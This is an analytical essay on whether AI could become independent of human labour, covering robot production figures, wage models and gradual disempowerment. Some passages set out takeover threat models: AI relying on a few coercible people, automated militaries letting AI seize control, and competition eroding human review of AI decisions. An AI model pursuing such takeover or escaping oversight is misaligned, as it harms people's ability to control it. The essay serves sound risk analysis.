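Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of the work in many physical jobs and hire people to do the rest. A robot bolted to a factory floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and it can do most of a task if someone puts a box of parts beside it. The company then expands by adding more robots and more people to work alongside them. On this view, rapid progress in robotics could continue for decades without making people unnecessary.

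The remaining jobs are also scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. Other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. Like the one missing task in the ten-task example, the absence of these workers could stop the whole chain.

Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will take over the odd jobs at about the same time. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with specialised software, and later a single kind of model learned to code, converse and write essays more or less together. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern because developers are now training AI on a broad range of physical tasks. One weakness of the analogy is that language models learned from text people had already written, and no comparable record exists of odd jobs such as crawling under buildings.

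Companies might not pay to remove the last 1%. Lee asked whether people actually limit how fast fabs run, because if they don't, an owner who removed them would save little beyond their wages. Cotra answered that AI companies are already straining TSMC's capacity, which creates pressure to expand production, and Collier added that attempts to build fabs in America run into a shortage of trained workers. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable but wondered whether the real obstacle to building them was tacit knowledge.

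The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Cotra here. Doh Seung-yong, head of digital transformation at SK hynix, told a conference in March that demand for AI was growing faster than chip manufacturing could expand. He said the company wants the autonomous fab because new fabs take so long to build that it also has to get more out of its existing ones (The Korea Times, 2026). SK hynix says it has already halved the time that maintenance and defect analysis take. Given how much SEMI reports a stopped machine costs, this does increase a fab's output. Labour relations are another motive for automation. Samsung's memory workers threatened to strike and won bonuses for 2026 that Saleem puts at around $400,000 each.

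But this is evidence about fabs, the most profitable part of the chain. Collier pointed out that a chip depends on thousands of components made further upstream, where the incentive to automate may be much weaker. Robots developed for fabs might eventually become cheap enough for upstream businesses such as gravel pits, but those businesses will probably keep hiring people until then.

### Routes without humanoid robots

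Self-sufficient AI might never need a workforce of humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research, and eventually developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Her January post describes microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that replicate within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. This would avoid the need for mines and chip factories, along with most of the mechanical problems of building humanoid robots.

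Lee doesn't rule this out. He compares it to flight, where aeroplanes surpass birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can also land on a branch. Engineers may need an entirely different technology to match a human finger's ability to heal after a cut, and he thinks developing it could take decades.

They disagree about how quickly a mind far beyond any human's could invent a radically new technology. Robot shipments and fab surveys provide no evidence about that. Cotra says only that it is hard to show this route is very unlikely. Anyone who gives it substantial weight should expect less warning than the robot route would provide.

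### Counting the people AI still needs

Cotra calls full self-sufficiency a late milestone and thinks weaker ones may matter more for policy. One is based on the number of people a given AI population depends on. She guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Lee didn't object, but neither of them has calculated the number, and it depends on who is included. For example, the count should perhaps include some of the farmers who feed the miners.

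Cotra asks whether AI might get by with a thousand unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. Lee agrees that AI could in theory run a society roughly this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, or at least far more than thousands, because the jobs are so scattered.

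Most of what would worry a government would happen before the number of people AI depends on reaches zero. An AI system that depends on tens of millions of people needs a functioning society, and those people could stop it by refusing to work. If it depended on a thousand, it would need only a small group who were willing to help or could be coerced. The last few hundred jobs might take decades to automate, but that delay would not make anyone safer.

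The date when the count reaches zero is also hard to observe. Cotra expects a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the chain and nobody knows how replaceable they are. The decline in the count could provide an earlier test of the two forecasts. Suppose, for illustration, that AI needs 30 million people today and that the number falls at a steady rate. Going from 30 million people to one takes about 25 halvings, so the number would have to halve roughly every five months to get there in ten years, or every two years to get there in fifty. A steady decline is unlikely, especially if general-purpose robots take over many jobs at once. Still, a careful count repeated over three or four years would show a large difference between these two rates.

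The number of people needed to produce AI has to be counted for a fixed amount of AI. If the industry grows tenfold while the number of people needed per chip halves, employment in AI production rises fivefold, even though AI has become less dependent on people.

### Robots in 2026

Both debaters would watch the production of humanoid robots, and Lee said a rapid rise in their number, even if the robots weren't very good, would be a sign that he was wrong. The number has risen rapidly, though estimates of it differ. For 2025, the research firm Omdia expected about 13,000 shipments worldwide, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Another research firm, IDC, counted around 18,000, as CGTN (2026) reported.

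Estimates of shipments for the first half of 2026 are further apart. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives the lowest, about 19,100, which is still nearly four times the 5,100 it gives for a year earlier. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites the head of a Chinese industry body, who claims over 40,000 for China alone, though the body may count machines that the analysts leave out.

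Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with the growth in humanoid robot shipments. At the start of 2026, Morgan Stanley predicted 14,000 shipments in China that year, then doubled its forecast to 28,000. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that by July the bank had raised it to 50,000.

Few of these robots do anything like a technician's job. Counterpoint Research finds that more than 60% went into entertainment, research and the production of training data. About 19% do service work such as greeting and guiding customers. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, or about 4,000 robots in total. TechNode reports a share of over 70% for industrial and commercial uses, perhaps because "commercial" can include robots rented for shows.

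IDC's figure of about $440 million in revenue for 2025 implies an average price of roughly $24,000 a robot, but that average includes many small robots. Of the 5,200 that the market leader AgiBot shipped that year, only 1,300 were full-size. UBTECH, whose customers for full-size models include factories, delivered 1,079 of them for 820 million yuan, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *UBTECH Robotics leads global market* (2026). That is about 760,000 yuan each, or over $100,000. Morgan Stanley doesn't seem to expect prices to collapse. Its forecasts for China, as Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) relays them, imply about $40,000 a robot in 2026 and $34,000 in 2030, although a shift towards larger robots could hide a steeper fall.

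Reliability is the biggest gap in the evidence. Shipment counts don't measure how many of last year's robots still work, or how many hours they run between repairs. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) reports significant advances at that year's humanoid half marathon in Beijing. This is encouraging evidence about legs and batteries, but running barely tests a robot's hands.

### Ten doublings

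In the debate, Cotra asked whether one should extrapolate if robots were good enough and production doubled every year. If manufacturers made 10,000 robots in year zero, roughly the scale of 2025, they would make 10,000 × 2ⁿ in year *n*, or 320,000 in year five and 10.24 million in year ten.

The number of robots at work depends on how long they last.

| Working life of each robot | Robots at work in year ten |
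|---|---|
| One week | about 200,000 |
| One year | about 10 million |
| Five years | about 20 million |

Extending robots' working life from a week to a year would increase the number at work as much as nearly six years of doubling production. Extending it further to five years would only double the number at work, because when production grows this fast, most robots are new anyway. Lee is therefore right that durability could decide the matter, but the robots need to last only a year or two rather than thirty.

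If the robots did last, there would be 100 million after a little over 12 years and a billion after nearly 16. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to numbers of that size, so he and Cotra disagree more about when the expansion starts than about how fast it goes. Cotra thinks it may have started already, with robot bodies that still need better software, while Lee thinks it can't start until someone builds a robot with all the capabilities of a human body.

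Robot production has recently been more than doubling each year, but forecasters expect growth to slow. IDC predicts more than 510,000 shipments in 2030, which it describes as growth of nearly 95% a year. Reaching that number from the roughly 50,000 that Counterpoint Research projects for 2026 would require growth of only 79% a year. At that rate, annual production would pass 10 million around 2035, about a year later than if it doubled every year.

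The trend could end well before then. Stage shows and laboratories need only a limited number of robots, so sales could level off at a few hundred thousand a year if factories don't start buying in large numbers. Factories may choose not to because specialised machines do most of the work for less, as Lee expects. Ten million full-size robots at UBTECH's 2025 price would cost over $1 trillion a year, so prices would have to fall or the robots would have to generate a great deal of revenue. Nearly all the robots sold today come from China, so a trade dispute could also disrupt the trend. Production of motors, batteries and chips would have to grow too, and a shortage of any of them could limit how many robots get built.

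Robot production could also speed up if robots began to build robots or if automated research produced much better control software. Cotra's forecast relies on large gains in AI's general intelligence over the decade. A model that could learn a maintenance job in an afternoon would make every existing robot more valuable, and factories might then buy all the robots that manufacturers could make.

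## Whether human work would keep its economic value

Even if machines could do all of AI research and AI production, people might still have jobs. An employer hires someone when the work is worth more than the wage, and that can be true even if a machine could do the work too. In the main economic models of full automation, wages adjust until everybody has work. The models differ on how much that work would pay, and in some, wages could fall too low to live on.

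### The price of a chip-hour

According to the principle of comparative advantage, which goes back to the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo, two parties can both gain from dividing up work even if one is better at every task. They gain when each does the work for which it gives up the least other output.

Suppose that in one hour an AI chip can do 50 units of clerical work or 1,000 units of engineering, while a person can do 5 units of clerical work or 10 of engineering. A person who spends ten hours on clerical work does 50 units, which frees a chip for an hour to do 1,000 units of engineering. If the person spent those ten hours on engineering instead, they would do only 100 units. So people should do the clerical work, and the economy produces more with them than without them.

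With the same numbers, an employer who needs 50 units of clerical work can hire a person for ten hours or rent a chip for one, so the person's hourly wage can't exceed a tenth of the chip's hourly rental price.

| Price of a chip-hour | Highest possible hourly wage | Pay for a year of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.20 | $400 |
| $20 | $2 | $4,000 |
| $200 | $20 | $40,000 |

If a chip-hour costs $2, anyone willing to work for 20 cents an hour could find a job but couldn't live on the pay. If scarce compute raised that price to $200, the same person could earn $20 an hour for the same work, even with equally capable machines. People could therefore stay employed while wages fall below subsistence, and whether wages fall that far depends on the price of compute.

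That price has to be compared with the price of food and housing. If AI made everything people buy a hundred times cheaper, 20 cents would buy as much as $20 does now. But food and housing need land, which AI can't manufacture, so they might not get cheaper as fast as compute.

The example also leaves out the chip time an AI system would spend working with people. An hour of human clerical work saves six minutes of chip time. If briefing the person and checking the result also takes six minutes, the employer gains nothing and won't hire at any wage. This is Cotra's supremacy threshold applied to a single job, and comparative advantage protects paid work only until AI reaches that threshold.

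### If essential tasks always remain

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) presents the most reassuring of the well-known models. In this model, the economy needs many different tasks, and doing more of one hardly makes up for doing less of another. Every year, machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do, so the automated share approaches 100% without ever reaching it.

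In Aghion and colleagues' simulation, labour still ends up with about two thirds of all income because of an effect that the economist William Baumol described in 1967. When productivity rises quickly in a sector such as agriculture, its prices fall. People don't buy enough extra food to make up for the lower price, so agriculture shrinks as a share of the economy, while sectors that are hard to improve grow. In the model, the automated tasks resemble agriculture. Their output becomes cheap, and most of the money goes to the few tasks that still need people.

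*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a 2026 essay, gives an example of the same effect. Desktop computer users now have 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that if American businesses had used machines only for the tasks that machines already did in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened, even though the machines themselves improved. On this estimate, better machines add little unless they also take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each year, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". Charles Jones also co-wrote the 2017 paper, so the two papers are not independent.

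If AI continues the historical pattern, the model projects that economic growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, the model projects infinite income around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last human tasks.

In a February 2026 talk, Jones and Tonetti described how labour's long-run share of income depends on what happens to the last few human tasks. If machines eventually do everything, labour's share goes to zero. If the human tasks dwindle but never disappear, the share going to owners of capital settles at around a third, leaving the rest to labour. If some fixed set of tasks stays with people permanently, the owners' share falls to zero and labour receives practically all income.

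### If human tasks run out

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine whether the tasks that only people can do would ever run out. They break work down into small mental operations, such as recognising an expression on a student's face, and rank these by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. As compute grows, machines can perform more of the operations on this list. Some work always remains for people if the list is endless, but if it ends, full automation arrives on a particular date.

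A finite list is defensible because a human brain can do only so much computation, which should limit how complex a task people can perform. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old operations, in the model's terms, in response to the common objection that technology has always created new jobs. Writing instructions for an AI model is a new occupation, for example, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a text, reading the reply and judging whether to try again. A machine that could do each of these could do the new job as soon as the job appeared.

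Even if there were always more tasks for people to do, wages could still fall, because they also depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. When machines take over a task, workers crowd into the tasks that remain, which lowers their pay. Investment in more machines raises pay again by making the remaining human work scarce relative to everything else.

Aghion and colleagues and Korinek and Suh use nearly the same formula for output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, it gives

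capital's income / labour's income = (β / (1 − β))² / (K / L)

where β is the share of tasks that machines do and K/L is the amount of capital per worker. Suppose, as an illustration, that machines do 90% of tasks and labour receives two thirds of income. The table shows what happens when machines take over more tasks, depending on how much the capital stock has grown by then.

| Share of tasks that machines do | Capital compared with the start | Output compared with the start | Wages compared with the start | Labour's share of income |
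|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 99% | 1 | 2.4 | 0.06 | 1.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 21 | 4.5 | 14% |
| 99% | 121 | 100 | 100 | 67% |
| 100% | 121 | 294 | 0.02 | under 0.01% |

If automation jumps from 90% to 99% before anyone has built more machines, wages fall by 94%. If capital has grown tenfold by then, wages are more than four times as high as at the start, although labour receives a much smaller share of a much larger total. If capital has grown 121-fold, labour keeps its two thirds. Then the last 1% of tasks goes, output nearly triples, and wages fall to about 2% of their starting level. (The last row follows Korinek and Suh in assuming that people can work alongside machines on automated tasks, where an hour of work is worth no more than a unit of capital.)

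Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise indefinitely. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise a little, then collapse before it is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last scenario, machines quickly take over a large part of the work, but a long tail of difficult tasks remains. Wages collapse at first, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

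In one economic model with an endless list of tasks and assumed values for saving and productivity, long-run wages collapse if machines take over more than about 18% of the remaining tasks each year. Wages grow fastest when the rate is 9%. The model is simplified, so these figures shouldn't be read as limits for a real economy. But it shows that fast automation could make wages collapse even if there were always some tasks left for people.

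### If compute can do everything essential

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that the number of human tasks is finite and that, by some date, a finite amount of compute will be enough to do any kind of work. This includes physical work, which computers do by controlling machines. The paper also assumes that compute then keeps growing without limit.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics. He shows that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of it too.

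Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage doesn't prevent human work from losing its economic value. Suppose AI did half of the essential tasks and people did the other half. The amount of AI would keep growing while the number of people stayed roughly fixed, so the economy would soon have far too much output from the AI tasks and too little from the human ones. The efficient response is to move some compute into the tasks that people do. Comparative advantage doesn't require both sides to specialise completely. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce everything and so set the prices at which the small one trades.

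From then on, labour adds to production in the same way as extra compute. An hour of work is worth the compute needed to replace it, so people earn the most in work that saves the most compute. In the chip example, an hour of clerical work saves a tenth of a chip-hour and an hour of engineering saves a hundredth, so people do clerical work. Supplementary work that only people do pays less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, because otherwise companies would automate it.

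In this model, wages stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income goes to zero. Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of how long that would take. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so 8 billion brains perform between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷. He estimates that the world's computers perform 10²¹. For labour's share to fall below 1%, computers would have to perform about 100 times as many operations as all human brains, which would take 23 to 30 doublings. His figures for 2007 and the 2023 estimate he cites imply that compute has doubled about every 1.6 years. At that rate, the process would take 37 to 47 years. It would take less time if compute grew faster or if AI needed much less computation than a brain to do the same job.

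Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced everything the old way, they would earn what they earned before. If that were more than they earn in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible if markets already use everyone efficiently. So their wages in the AI economy must be at least as high as before.

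This proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If it applied to the real world, average wages could not fall below subsistence as long as people could live on their wages before AI. But a zone without AI would also need land, water and energy, and the AI economy might outbid it for them. For example, a farmer would lose a field to a company willing to pay ten times as much to cover it with solar panels. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails in this case. He expects the damage to be limited because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and land rents combined would still rise, though this would do little for workers who own no land.

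Korinek and Suh find that scarce resources considerably worsen the outlook for wages. In one simulation, they assume that a fixed resource such as minerals receives 10% of income and that machines take over tasks at the slow historical pace. Wages peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though machines never take over every task. But if AI also automates research, productivity may rise so quickly that even the lowest wage in the model grows without limit. They consider both effects plausible but don't combine them in one model.

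Restrepo's guarantee is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse because they use different baselines. Restrepo compares the AI economy with one that has no compute, while Korinek and Suh measure the fall from a peak created by partial automation. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages under full automation are exactly what they would be if machines did nothing, so workers could lose all their wage gains since the Industrial Revolution and Restrepo's proof would still hold.

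The more basic disagreement is about whether machines will ever do every essential task. Aghion and colleagues' two-thirds share depends on there always being another essential task left to automate. Restrepo assumes that machines will eventually do them all, and Korinek and Suh work out both cases. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's model so that physical tasks take more compute to automate than mental ones, and finds that labour can keep a positive share of income even if compute grows without limit. But labour keeps that share permanently only if people always do some essential physical work. If automating that work takes a large but finite amount of compute, labour still loses its share, only later, because compute in Restrepo's model eventually becomes plentiful enough. Cotra and Lee's disagreement about robots therefore bears on wages too.

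### Work that people might keep

Some jobs may survive because customers want a person. Restrepo mentions live performance and hospitality, but he doubts that this preference would persist in all jobs. An AI therapist might know a patient perfectly, never tire and be available at any hour. Parents would probably not refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because it came from an AI. In his model, enough compute can make up for whatever a machine lacks, so the cost of that compute limits what a person can charge for the same work.

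This limit does not apply when buyers specifically want a human to do the work. For example, compute cannot replace a human pianist for a concertgoer who insists on one. As owners of compute grew richer, they could bid up the price of such concerts, and pianists might earn a lot. How many people could earn a living this way depends on consumers' tastes, and the models contain no evidence about those.

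The law could also reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society chooses to keep human, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. With enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even when full automation is technically possible. But this protection may not last. Keeping human judges would be hard to justify if AI judges proved much fairer, and robot priests might become difficult to tell from human ones.

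Reserving jobs on this scale would also be expensive. In a simulation where full automation is possible after 20 years, a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible starts holding automation back in year 14. Wages then rise exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually reaches almost 100% of what the economy could have produced.

Accountability might be another reason to employ people, since a court can't imprison an AI model. A law could require a named engineer to answer for every bridge that AI designs. If signing were a formality, one engineer could sign for thousands of bridges, so the law would create few jobs. If engineers had to check each design properly, the number of engineers would limit how many bridges the country could build, and a country without the law could build more.

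None of these jobs would make people necessary for output under the removal test. If every pianist and priest left, chip factories and research laboratories would carry on as before. Removing judges or the engineers who sign off on bridges could stop much work, but only because a rule required them, and machines could resume the work once someone changed the rule. Such rules can still matter a great deal to the people whose jobs depend on them, and they may slow the transfer of decisions to AI if competition doesn't weaken them first.

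Ownership is different because owners don't have to work. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute. A person with a large enough stake could live well even if their wage were 20 cents an hour or nothing. Restrepo suggests taxing this income to fund a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land and sharing its returns. Under either policy, people could prosper even if their work were no longer needed for production.

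### Jobs and output in 2026

So far there is no sign of a general collapse in employment. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford, August 2026) did find that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

AI could plausibly cause such a gap, because employers tend to give beginners well-defined tasks that are easy to check, and AI is best at those. But a comparison between groups can't rule out other causes. The industries that use AI most might have hired too many people a few years earlier, or managers might have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do later. The gap also doesn't mean that 19% of these young people are unemployed, since some may have taken other work.

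The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026, draw on a Census question about whether firms use AI. The share of US firms that do rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, it would take another 13 years for every firm to use AI. This share is also a poor measure of how much firms still depend on workers, because a firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts the same as one that has replaced its accounts department.

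Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30% (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

This is roughly what we would expect if coding is only part of the work. Suppose 180% more activity means that coding went 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before. By Amdahl's law, a 30% rise in releases would then imply that coding had made up about 36% of the time needed for a release. The true share could be quite different, because the extra activity might just reflect smaller, more frequent changes. The downloads suggest a further limit, since people have only so much time to try new software. A developer who releases twice as many programs may find it harder to attract users than to produce the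 programs.

### Why passing a job-task benchmark doesn't automate the job

Models matched industry experts on GDPval with little visible effect on the economy. The full version of the benchmark has 1,320 tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. Epoch AI argues that GDPval shares a weakness with most benchmarks. Researchers need to run benchmarks often and score them quickly, so they choose tasks with cleaner instructions and a more definite end than real work usually has.

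In early 2026, an Epoch AI staff member tried to automate three parts of his job. He gave the AI 30 to 60 minutes of his attention per task and asked whether he would use the result.

| Task | What happened | When he gave AI an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over forty parameters | The site worked, but many predictions were wrong and some features were missing | Late 2027 |
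| Write an article from survey data supplied to the AI | After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, he would still rather have rewritten it from scratch | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | One agent struggled to copy and paste; another moved the main text but invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

The last task takes him about two hours and is mostly tedious. He found it much easier than programming the website, but the agents did worst at it. Agents are particularly weak at tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking. Epoch AI cites a finding that the time horizons METR measures are 40 to 100 times shorter for this kind of work, so an AI that can handle a five-hour programming task might manage only a three-minute task of this kind.

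This evidence is limited to one person's judgement of three tasks. Newer models have since surpassed the ones he used, so some of the failures may no longer occur. But when Epoch AI later tried newer models on its own work, none met its standard for an employee.

He didn't expect to lose his job by 2029 even if his forecasts for all three tasks came true. As in the "expanding pie" picture of AI research, he would probably move on to other tasks. For example, Epoch AI's staff prepare questions before they record a podcast. If AI wrote better questions, the difficult part would be understanding the answers and following up in a way that interests listeners. People often don't notice such tasks until the easier ones are gone. Forecasts of a job's automation that are based on when AI will master one activity therefore tend to give dates that are too early. He still expected AI to take over the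 whole job a handful of years after it could do large parts of it.

### Why wages may give little warning

Steady employment in 2026 is good evidence that the obsolescence regime hasn't begun, but poor evidence about how far away it is. In Korinek and Suh's model, partial automation raises wages until shortly before they collapse. In one of their examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and tasks are very poor substitutes for one another. Wages climb steeply to record highs by the time machines do about 80% of tasks, then begin to plunge at around 83% and lose about 85% of their value.

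How much warning workers get could depend on what limits automation. In Restrepo's analysis, if AI could already do the work but compute were scarce, companies would automate gradually and wages for any one skill would change smoothly. If compute were instead plentiful and companies were waiting for better software, each breakthrough would spread at once. Workers whose skills machines couldn't yet replace would earn large premiums, then lose them suddenly when a breakthrough automated those skills.

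Wages can also fall without human work permanently losing its value. Korinek and Suh describe what happens when AI suddenly becomes able to do a large group of tasks but there aren't enough chips to do them all. People and chips do the same work, so an hour of human work earns what the equivalent amount of compute earns. Earnings for both fall as companies install more chips. Once chips have taken over those tasks completely, wages start to rise again if there are other tasks for the workers to move to.

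Forecasters could therefore compare the pay for a job with the cost of the compute that could do it. If pay stays high while that cost falls, the job probably still includes something AI can't do, or customers or the law require a person. If pay starts to fall with the cost of compute in one occupation after another, including those that displaced workers move into, people are running out of tasks that only they can do.

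## How competition could move decisions from people to AI

People could lose their influence over what happens even if they kept their incomes and the law protected their jobs. This is the third meaning of obsolescence, in which AI makes the decisions that matter and people go along with them. Managers, generals and ministers might find, for one kind of decision after another, that they do better by following AI's advice than by overruling it. Control could pass to AI this way without a rebellion by machines or a vote to hand over power.

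### From advice to deference

Decisions of a given kind begin to move from people to AI when the AI's advice becomes better than an experienced person's judgement. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on loans. The AI is right 95% of the time and a human reviewer 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree about 18.5% of applications, and the AI is right in 77% of those cases. A reviewer who always insisted on their own answer would lower the bank's accuracy from 95% to 85%. The reviewer can help only by recognising the disagreements in which the AI is wrong. If the AI improves to 99%, it is wrong in only about one disagreement in 18.

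Checking also takes time. Suppose a right decision earns the bank $1,000 and a wrong one costs it $5,000. An hour's review stops half of the wrong decisions and doesn't block any right ones, which raises the average profit per decision from $700 to $825. But one reviewer can check eight decisions a day, for a profit of $6,600. A rival whose reviewer checks one decision in twenty gets through 160 a day and makes $113,000, if there are that many loans to decide on. The bank that checks every decision has to check fewer or lose business.

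In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to push companies throughout the economy to give AI more control. Those that keep strict human oversight would fall behind, perhaps until they could no longer compete. Cotra described a similar dilemma in AI research to 80,000 Hours. If people check everything the AI systems do, they slow progress, but if they don't, they give those systems the power to take over.

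Taking decisions back from AI gets harder as people lose the skill to make them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies and workers have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to acquire it, so the decline can begin before AI is ready. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how large firms now develop senior staff by hiring graduates, giving them the simplest tasks, and promoting those who learn how the company works. A firm that gives those tasks to AI saves money at once, but years later it has nobody to promote. If it then wanted people to make its decisions again, it would have to train them from the beginning while its rivals carried on.

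### Where the comparison with chess fails

Chess has already gone through this process. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a human partner who defers to the program on every move as "pure deadweight", though that person still formally chooses each move. Similarly, a chief executive could sign off on all of a company's decisions without making any of them.

But a chess game has fixed rules and a clear result within hours, and losing does little harm, so players can easily find out whether overruling the program helps. Companies face larger and less predictable losses. In the loan example, the bank that checked one decision in twenty would lose money if a wrong decision cost more than about $19,500, while the bank that checked everything would stay profitable until mistakes cost $38,000. Between these figures, competition favours the careful bank. Better AI would shift this range. If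 the AI were right 99% of the time, the less careful bank could survive mistakes costing up to about $100,000. Human review should therefore last longest where mistakes are disastrous and the company responsible has to pay for them.

An essay on the blog Windows on Theory considers a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. It argues that the second firm would not obviously win, because a greater ability to process information brings diminishing returns and helps much less in some fields than in chess. This is plausible for a decision such as whether to enter a new market, where luck matters a great deal and the result takes years to appear, but less so for the thousands of daily decisions about prices and stock. A company might therefore keep a human chief executive while AI made nearly all the other decisions and supplied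 most of what the chief executive knew.

Armies, like chess players, have opponents who can exploit any delay. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes military AI that processes large amounts of sensor data, and warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too much. Unlike chess players, armies seldom fight an equal opponent, so they have few chances to learn whether their officers should have overruled the machine. An army might defer to AI too early because it feared that its rival already had, and this mistake could start a war. Cotra expects every country to depend wholly on an automated military by the time AI reaches supremacy in AI production. AI systems could then easily take over the world if they wanted to.

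Governments face weaker competition, since citizens can't quickly switch to a faster one. They also have to decide what to aim for, such as how much to spend on pensions and how much on schools, and competition doesn't settle which answer is right. AI could predict the effects of each budget better than any minister without determining which one to choose. But Kulveit and colleagues suggest that politicians may come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. A minister who chose among three options that AI had drafted, using forecasts that AI had made, would have much less influence than ministers are supposed to have.

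### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if people gave up their roles in this way throughout society. They argue that institutions have served people reasonably well so far for two reasons. People control institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions have also needed people's labour, taxes and cooperation, which limited how badly they could treat them. They think people probably underestimate how much this need has mattered, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Losing it would also weaken deliberate control. For example, a strike achieves little if machines can do the strikers' work.

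People earn money by working and influence what companies produce by spending it. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. If that income went to the owners of machines instead, companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss of influence. Under relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today while AI systems made more and more of the economic decisions. Under absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy looked prosperous.

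States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged states to provide schools and extend political rights, since they wanted educated workers and motivated armies. Relying on people also limited repression, because police officers and soldiers can refuse an order. An automated force might never refuse, and it could detect a protest movement while the movement was still small. The closest existing comparison is rentier states, which rely on revenue from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

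The argument about culture is less familiar. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to spread them, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear too. AI systems that write, recommend and talk to one another could keep a harmful idea going without human followers. Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023, is a small precedent that did little harm. Users posted their conversations with it, those posts became part of later training data, and models from other companies can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

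Fixing one of these systems may put more strain on another. If the state supported everyone whose job had disappeared, people would rely on that support when the state needed them least. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that many citizens might then become full-time activists, because campaigning for a larger payment would be their only way to get ahead. That would give governments a reason to reduce citizens' influence.

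This could happen even if AI obeys its users. The argument does assume that institutions treat people well largely because they need them, and the historical evidence for that is mixed. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But it still taxes its citizens and needs their work, so its history doesn't show what would happen if that need disappeared altogether. The comparison with oil states suggests that countries with weak institutions would be in danger first.

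### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine use the same comparison but worry mainly about powerful people. Resource-rich states often neglect their citizens because their wealth doesn't come from taxing human work. Drago and Laine argue that AI that can do people's jobs would give governments and companies everywhere a similar source of wealth, so they would lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. They call this the intelligence curse.

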